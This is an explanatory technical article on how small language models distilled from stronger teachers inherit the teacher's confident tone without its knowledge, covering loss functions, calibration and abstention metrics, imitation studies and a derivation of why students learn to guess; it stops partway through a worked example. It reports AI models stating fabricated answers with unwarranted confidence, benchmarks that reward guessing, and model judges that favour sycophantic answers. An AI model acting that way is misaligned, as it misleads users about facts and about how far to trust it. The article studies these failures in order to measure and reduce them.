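# Honesty risks when small language models are distilled from stronger teachers

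## What is distillation, and what would make a distilled model honest?

Distillation is training one AI model on the output of another. With language models, developers collect answers or probabilities from a large, capable model, the teacher, and train a second, usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. The student is cheaper to run and can come close to the teacher on the tasks its training covered, but it usually stores far fewer facts. If it picks up the teacher's confident tone without the knowledge behind it, its wrong answers will read just like the teacher's right ones. Judging how serious this problem is requires an account of where a student's knowledge comes from and a way to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

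### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts each token in an enormous body of text and an optimiser adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, to give more probability to the token that really came next. Facts help with prediction, so many of them end up stored in the parameters, though some only weakly. Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions paired with good answers. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes world knowledge to pretraining and describes post-training as bringing out behaviour such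 as following instructions.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence for that division. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on factual questions. In one run, the base model could already answer half of the questions at least sometimes, and could never answer the other half. It learned the unfamiliar half much more slowly, and its accuracy on held-out questions peaked when it had learned most of the familiar facts and only a few of the new ones. With enough passes over the data, PaLM 2-S reproduced every training answer, so fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it does so slowly.

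The broader claim that post-training only surfaces what a model learned in pretraining is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a good deal of post-training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reframe the question as how long a program must be added to a model for it to reach a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Their tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, so the finding bears more on skills than on stored facts. For facts, the slow learning that Gekhman and colleagues observed is more relevant evidence.

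Pretraining also leaves gaps, above all among rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot, and this line is different for a small student and a large teacher.

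### Three ways to distil

The same notation works for all three. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The teacher assigns token $a$ the probability $q(a \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the student assigns it $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$. Training changes only the student's parameters, $\theta$. The vocabulary $V$ is the set of all tokens.

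The simplest method, output-only distillation or imitation, needs nothing but the teacher's text. Developers send prompts to the teacher, save each answer $y^*$, and fine-tune the student to minimise the cross-entropy on it:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Each term is zero if the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples generated by a model. It is also the method available to anyone who can query a closed commercial model, because its interface usually returns little besides text.

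A sampled answer doesn't show how sure the teacher was. If a teacher splits its probability 60 to 40 between two dates for a battle, the saved answer contains only one of them. Cui and Pei (2026) observe in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that the usual practice is to sample one answer per prompt, which discards the teacher's uncertainty. Thinking Machines describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, which leads to the same objective as using the full probabilities. Both are correct, because the 60 to 40 split reappears only over many samples of the same question.

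Logit distillation avoids the problem by using the probabilities themselves. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) At every position the student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution, and the usual measure of mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{q(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

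The inner sum runs over every token the teacher might have produced, weighted by the teacher's probability of producing it. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, since the two quantities differ only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. In the battle example, the student would now be trained on both dates and their weights. This method requires access to the teacher's scores, and in this form of the loss the two models must share a vocabulary.

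Both methods commonly train the student on text that another author wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, including its own mistakes, and may wander into territory that the training examples never covered. Song and Zheng cite a classical worst-case result in which a small imitation error $\epsilon$ per step can cost an amount of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation answers this by having the student write the response, $\hat{y}$, and the teacher score each token of it. A common loss is the reverse KL:

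$$L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, \hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a \in V} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{q(a \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that most earlier implementations skip the sum over the vocabulary and compute the difference of log-probabilities only for the token the student wrote, which gives the same value on average. They list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families that use on-policy distillation. The teacher can also be a copy of the student with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. This help is called privileged context because the student won't have it when deployed.

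Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes which errors the loss penalizes. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. When the teacher splits its probability between two answers and the student is too limited to match it, the student will tend to spread its probability over both answers under forward KL and concentrate it on one under reverse KL.

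None of these losses has a term for truth. In one post, Thinking Machines describes a small Qwen3 student that got a question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it treated the question as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that solves the question, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. The post also warns that a student trained on a teacher's text can learn the teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

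### What honesty means here

A distilled model is honest when its claims, and the confidence with which it states them, match what it has grounds to assert. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, and point out that a model can be dishonest in this sense even if it is often correct, and honest even if it is occasionally wrong. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a model may hold a fact in its parameters and still fail to express it. The standard therefore depends on the model, and the same unhedged statement may be honest from the teacher but dishonest from the student.

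If a student model gives the wrong year for a treaty but says it is unsure, it has made a fairly harmless error. If it gives the wrong year with no caveat, it misleads the reader about both the treaty and how far to trust the answer. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. If the student has no information about the treaty and names a year anyway, it has failed to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". This is a failure even if the guess is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

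Deliberate deception is different. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true.

Şenol and colleagues offer some evidence that these distinctions show up in practice. They wrote 3,000 questions whose answers a model should not have, or probably does not have: questions about invented entities, events after its training data ended, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document in the prompt. They labelled each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, confidently correct or confidently wrong. Combined honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, although the same models were nearly perfect at finding a fact that a document did contain. Models that showed more restraint were not reliably better at judging how confident to be, though 14 models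 is a small sample for settling this.

### How researchers measure it

The first three measures come from sorting a model's responses to $N$ questions into correct, wrong and abstained. Accuracy is the number correct divided by $N$, the error rate is the number wrong divided by $N$, and the abstention rate is the number of abstentions divided by $N$. Some studies divide the wrong answers by attempted questions only, which gives a higher error rate for any model that abstains, so it helps to check which denominator a study uses.

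The other measures need a confidence for each answer. Researchers either take it from the model's token probabilities or ask the model to state a number, which is verbalised confidence. Şenol and colleagues, for instance, ask in a separate turn for a figure from 0 to 100. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, which Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, writes in this form:

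$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, which are sorted into $M$ bins by confidence. $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is its size, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

The overconfidence gap is a cruder measure. It is the model's mean stated confidence minus its accuracy on the questions it answered. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average and a negative gap means it is underconfident, but opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 60% of them right, then states 60% confidence on the other half and gets 90% of them right. Its overconfidence gap is zero, but its expected calibration error is 0.30.

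The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better, and unlike the other two it also rewards knowing more.

Two question sets recur in this research. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the small models gpt-4o-mini and o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than their larger counterparts, and suggests that small models hold less world knowledge. TriviaQA, which Joshi and colleagues published in 2017, is older and easier. It has about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts,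 with supporting documents that researchers leave out to test memory. A response is correct if it matches the reference answer or one of its listed aliases. The standard grading has no mark for abstention, so "I don't know" counts as wrong unless the experimenters add one.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a teacher and its student answer the same 100 questions, with a stated confidence of 90% on every answer. The teacher gets 90 right and the student 30. The overconfidence gap, which is confidence minus accuracy, is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for the teacher and 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the student. For the Brier score, each correct answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The teacher's score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09, and the student's is (30 × 0.01 + 70 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.57.

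Now let the student know exactly as much as before but claim 30%.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Student copying the teacher's confidence | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student stating its own confidence | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |

Of the student's 0.57, 0.36 comes from confidence copied from the teacher and would disappear if the student claimed 30% instead. The other 0.21 reflects what the student does not know. Claiming 30% on every answer makes the student perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the reader identify which 30 answers to believe.

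A more useful student would answer the 30 questions it knows and abstain on the other 70. A student that gets the same 30 right but invents answers to the other 70 would tie with it on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Both score 30%, though their error rates are 0% and 70%. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports a similar result for two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

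Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess can only gain points, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. The abstaining student scores 30 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9, while the inventing one scores −40 at 0.5 and −600 at 0.9. A student that abstained on all 100 questions would make no errors but would be useless, and it would score 0 at either threshold.

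## Do imitation models copy the teacher's style more than its competence?

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned freely available language models on text from ChatGPT and concluded that the resulting student models nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024; preprint 2023) by building their own imitation models and measuring style and knowledge separately. Their study remains the usual starting point for the view that student models pick up a teacher's style more readily than its abilities.

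### The 2023 experiment

Gudibande and colleagues studied both broad and targeted imitation of ChatGPT. For broad imitation, they used ChatGPT output already posted online, mainly some 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT and 27,000 answers from a public collection that compares ChatGPT with human writers. For targeted imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark that tests factual knowledge of Wikipedia subjects. They trained the student models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so this was output-only distillation.

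At first the results surprised the researchers. The base models often failed to follow an instruction at all, while the imitation models stayed on task. Seventy-one crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority view counted. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

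After broad imitation, however, the students scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on benchmarks of exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Natural Questions. Adding more ChatGPT text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model improved both the benchmark scores and the judges' ratings.

### Tone is cheap to copy

To measure style, the researchers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first, since even a perfect copy would not match every time. They used GPT-4 to classify whether an answer had an authoritative tone.

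| | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student matched the tone of its teacher, ChatGPT, within the first 20 million tokens, but at that point it still produced a list in only half the cases where ChatGPT did.

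Later studies found something similar with other teachers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student's word frequencies closely resembled those of its teacher, the large open model DeepSeek-R1, notably for logical connectors and human-sounding expressions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues trained students on long solutions or on solutions from a large teacher. The tokens whose ranking changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

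The 2023 finding still holds for tone, which is among the first things a student learns from a teacher's text. But none of these studies measured calibration. GPT-4 labeled the prose, but the studies did not collect the students' estimates of how likely their answers were to be right.

### Broad imitation did not add facts

Natural Questions scores changed very differently from tone:

| Student | Base model | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
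|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Part of the drop after broad imitation may come from the scoring rather than from forgetting. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference. The prompt asks for one or two words, but these students had just learned to write conversational paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between chat-style training data and the benchmarks. This objection applies less to MMLU, because they took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Broad imitation didn't improve MMLU scores either.

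Targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. The six thousand examples more likely taught the student to retrieve what it had already stored and give it in the expected form, since they can hardly have contained the answers to many of the test questions. Gudibande and colleagues take this view of fine-tuning in general, and it is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' observation that models learn new facts slowly. The 7-billion-parameter model, which presumably had less to retrieve, closed 5 points of a 14-point gap.

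The researchers name several possible confounders. OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's pretraining data, so the model may have seen some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap between its scores and those of the imitation models. The researchers used the teacher only as a source of text, although it could also have guided reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training rewards the good ones. They also collected their data by fairly simple methods. This mattered a great deal, because two years later other developers got much better results from imitation alone with different data.

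### Why the raters missed the errors

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods for reinforcement learning improve on the REINFORCE algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a policy, the rule for choosing actions, directly from the rewards that follow, which vary so much between attempts that learning is unstable. Actor-critic methods steady the updates by adding a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT explained roughly this. The best student's answer had the same layout, with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. But it stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. The researchers judged the answer "completely inaccurate despite sounding authoritative".

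Anyone who knows these algorithms would spot the mistake quickly. The crowdworkers had no particular expertise and were told to pick the better answer overall. The researchers had left out coding prompts because such workers cannot review them reliably, but the same problem arises with any technical subject. Anyone can judge layout and fluency without the knowledge or time needed to check a claim.

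Still, some of the favourable ratings were correct, because many requests to a chatbot involve few facts. The researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand and classed 31% as requests to generate text and 16% as general questions. A student that has learned to follow instructions can write a good birthday poem, and a rater who calls it a tie with ChatGPT's may be right. The 70% figure therefore combines a real improvement in following instructions with errors that raters overlooked, and the study doesn't separate the two.

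### Do judges still reward confident style?

Judges' preferences affect training as well as leaderboards. Developers use them to choose training data and to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the judges favour confident prose, training will produce more of it.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the model judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers containing phrases that signal certainty or doubt, and more strongly against those expressing doubt. People may not share this bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models penalised expressions of uncertainty but humans did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that model evaluators leaned towards vague answers more than human annotators did. They also chose the sycophantic answer, the one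 that flatters or agrees with the user, about 75–85% of the time, while humans chose it about half the time.

Recent judges are much less swayed by a confident tone alone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B did so 92–93% of the time. Fabricated citations misled the judges more. When the wrong answer had them and the correct one had no citations, the three judges were right 79%, 71% and 51% of the time, the last no better than chance. Adding a warning about this bias to the judge's instructions raised the scores to 91%, 83% and 75%.

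These results probably make the judges look more reliable than they are. TruthfulQA was public before any of the three models existed, so their training data may have included the answers, and a judge that has the answer doesn't need to rely on tone. The actor-critic case is harder because the rater doesn't have the answer. Weaker judges are also more easily swayed by style, so a developer who uses a small judge to save money makes the problem worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured verbosity bias by padding answers with harmless filler, and reports a bias of 0.55 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

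Recent evidence on what people prefer concerns formatting more than tone. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After accounting for which models were competing and for other formatting, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% when they also accounted for length and language. Lists, which the 2023 students had learned to copy well, were not reliably associated with winning in that fuller analysis. These are correlations, and a well-formatted answer may be better in other ways too. *RSI Arena* (2026) also found that people prefer longer and more formatted answers, and notes that Arena.ai, a large public leaderboard, has adjusted its default ranking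 for style since May 2025.

Whether people can recognise a wrong answer when they read one is a separate question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Because the chatbots argued for assigned answers, the study measures persuasion rather than the effect of tone. But participants could not tell a good adviser from a bad one without seeing the correct answers,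 and the 2023 crowdworkers did not have the correct answers either.

### Reasoning transfers far better

The clearest evidence against applying the 2023 study's conclusion to all imitation models comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its model R1 and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. It used no reinforcement learning on these students, so they learned by imitating text, the same method Gudibande and colleagues had studied. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

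| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not distilled from R1) | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o is a poor baseline for judging what distillation added, since none of these students started from it. In the same paper, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier mathematics model without this training, solved 7.9% of the AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0%, well below the distilled model of the same size. The students had become better at mathematics, since AIME answers are numbers that a program can check and a confident tone can't raise the score.

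The students improved unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter student scored about six times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but no higher on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA. This is what one would expect if students learn a way of working from text more easily than they learn knowledge, although GPQA cannot cleanly separate reasoning from knowledge.

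A likely reason is that a worked solution shows the procedure. The same few steps, such as setting up an equation, checking a result or going back to try another approach, recur across thousands of problems, so the student gets a lot of practice at them. A fact, by contrast, may appear in only one example and help with only one question.

Two findings suggest that the student learns the form of the reasoning even when its content is faulty. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's solutions could improve a student's reasoning even when they ended in wrong answers, and could help more than correct solutions written by people. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that OpenThinker-Unverified-32B, a student trained on unverified solutions, improved substantially, though less than a sister model trained on verified ones. Style and competence are hard to separate here because a stylistic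 token such as "Wait" often introduces a check in a chain of reasoning.

A student model's written reasoning can also mislead, because it looks like the basis for the answer even when it isn't. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) examined students with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found that many correct answers followed incorrect reasoning. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, the answer was correct but the reasoning was incorrect in 71.5% of cases, while both were correct in only 22.6%.

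Very small students also benefit less from long solutions. Li and colleagues trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores over five benchmarks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 27.0 after training on long solutions and 34.2 after training on short ones. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher after training on long solutions, with 73.0 against 59.3 for short ones. Long solutions began to give better results than short ones between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a small student trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and never stopped.

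The size of the teacher mattered less. The smallest Qwen student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 3.5 points lower with a 72-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one. Both 3-billion-parameter students scored slightly higher with the larger teacher, but their gains of 0.3 and 1.6 points are too small to mean much, because a single problem on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, counts for 3.3 points. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short worked better than either alone.

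Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had less trouble than a general one of the same size. DeepSeek succeeded with a student that small, but it used about a hundred times as many examples, so the two results don't conflict. AIME may overstate such students' ability, however. *Alice in Wonderland* tested models on variations of simple problems and found that most of the distilled models with 32 or 70 billion parameters were right 40–60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed below 20%, as did ordinary models without reasoning training.

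Students therefore do learn reasoning procedures from their teachers' text. The gains are large and well documented for students with about 7 billion parameters or more, and more fragile for smaller ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and a student with a high AIME score may still recall facts less well than the model it started from.

### Stored facts

Few experiments directly test whether a teacher's factual knowledge passes through its text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned a teacher on a benchmark, had it answer 3,000 unrelated general questions, and trained students on those answers. The students never saw the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. A control student, whose teacher had not trained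 on the benchmark, scored 49.2%, so the extra training alone cannot explain the gain. When the teacher's output consisted only of number sequences, the student still reached 56.3%, compared with 47.4% for its control.

The teacher probably did not pass on facts. The ARC teacher had trained on different questions from those in the test, so it had mostly become better at that type of question, and a list of numbers contains no information about science.

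GPQA is a closer test of specific knowledge because the teachers had trained on its evaluation questions. The Qwen teacher scored 57% and the Gemma teacher 65%. After training on the teachers' text, the four students' average rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so five points amount to about ten questions, and most of the results come from a single training run.

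The ARC result was also uneven. The smaller Gemma student improved only from 77.8% to 78.2%, although its teacher was almost 11 points ahead. Refusal rules that the researchers planted in other teachers hardly passed through text. Every student also came from the same model family as its teacher, and Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits passed through number sequences only between models with a shared base. A student trained on the output of another company's closed model would not share a base with its teacher.

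The 2023 finding still holds for stored facts, though text on a chosen subject can help a student make better use of what it already knows. None of these experiments gave a small student a large teacher's general knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weaker base model would take an imitation dataset far closer in size to the pretraining data, which they put at roughly a thousand times what they had used. Their models had learned the confident tone from at most 20 million tokens.

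## Why does learning from a better-informed teacher teach a student to guess?

Training text written by a teacher contains the teacher's answers but doesn't show what the teacher knew. A student that lacks the knowledge can still lower its loss by producing the same kind of answer, so it learns to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea and cite versions of it from 2021 onwards. The idea has a short mathematical derivation and a fair amount of experimental support, although the best-known experiment supports it less directly than people often assume.

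### Answers without the knowledge behind them

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If the training data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the base model has stored the answer, it learns to output that fact. If the data also includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has not stored the answer, "Solo", it learns to produce a title without any basis for it. Both labels are correct, but the second is harmful because it doesn't match what the model has stored. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more for this reason.

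Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, worked out the argument in more detail. He limits it to questions that a model must answer from memory, leaving out creative writing and tasks such as summarising a supplied text. When a training example contains a fact the model lacks, the model may simply memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use. Developers want the model to generalise, but the general habit it learns from such an example is making up answers. Goldberg applies this to open models trained on GPT output. Their base models hold different facts from OpenAI's, so they learn to invent answers when GPT has a fact they lack, and may learn to abstain when they have a fact GPT lacks. He proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy because it scores the model's own answers, and made-up ones will usually score badly.

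Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might store the new fact, giving the model grounds for its answer. Testing this required an experiment. The second was that the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, had found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning. That result covers tasks such as summarisation, where the facts are in the prompt, so it does not apply to questions answered from memory.

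### The lowest-loss student copies an average

The argument can be made exact. Treat a whole answer as a single choice, $y$, and let $s(x)$ stand for everything about question $x$ that the student can use to choose an answer. If the student has no useful way to tell two questions apart, they have the same $s$. With $q$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the student, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid s(x))\right]$$

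The student must use one distribution for all the questions that share the same $s$, so only the teacher's average over those questions affects the loss:

$$\bar{q}(y \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,q(y \mid x) \mid s(x) = s\,\right]$$

The loss on that group of questions then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar{q}(y \mid s)\,\log \pi(y \mid s) = H\bigl(\bar{q}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar{q}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

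The student can change only the KL term, so the lowest-loss student has $\pi(y \mid s) = \bar{q}(y \mid s)$.

Now let $y$ be "I don't know". If the student cannot tell a group of questions apart, it abstains on them exactly as often as the teacher did on average. The student's knowledge affects only which questions it groups together. Sampling from $\bar{q}$ is also equivalent to picking a possible fact at random, weighted by plausibility, and then answering as a teacher who knew that fact would. This is why the student's guesses sound as assured as the teacher's answers.

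The same result appears in research on robots and game-playing agents, where the teacher often has information that the student cannot observe. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved it in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, where they call it "policy averaging" and illustrate it with a game of three or more doors. One door earns 1 point but opens only with a fixed code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. The others open freely. One of these, chosen afresh each game, earns 2 points, and the rest lose 2 points. The teacher can see which door earns 2 points and always opens it. A student that cannot see this learns to open one of the free doors at random, and with four doors in total it loses two thirds of a point per game on average. It never learns to use the coded door, because the teacher never needs it. Saying "I don't know" is a similar option for a language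 model, because a well-informed teacher rarely says it and so gives the student few examples.

According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap disappears if the teacher's extra information makes no difference to what the teacher does, given what the student observes. A teacher that answered only questions the student could also answer would meet this condition.

Language models differ from these agents in that the student reads the same question as the teacher but lacks stored facts about the person or place in it. With enough passes over the data, the student can memorise each training answer and so tell those questions apart. Memorisation doesn't help with new questions, where the student falls back on the average.

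The result also depends on the loss. It holds for training on sampled text and for forward KL. On-policy distillation often uses reverse KL, for which the best student distribution is a normalised geometric mean:

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid x) \mid s\right]\bigr)$$

A geometric mean gives little weight to any specific guess, because the teacher gives that guess low probability for most questions in the group. Reverse KL can therefore, in principle, favour "I don't know", provided the teacher gives it more probability than it gives to wrong answers.

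### Forty-eight Norwegian towns

Suppose users ask a student where various little-known Norwegian painters were born. The student can infer from each question that the person is a Norwegian painter, but has stored nothing else about them. Assume, for illustration, that 30% of such painters come from Oslo, 15% from Bergen, 10% from Trondheim, and 1% from each of 45 smaller towns. The teacher has stored every birthplace and always answers.

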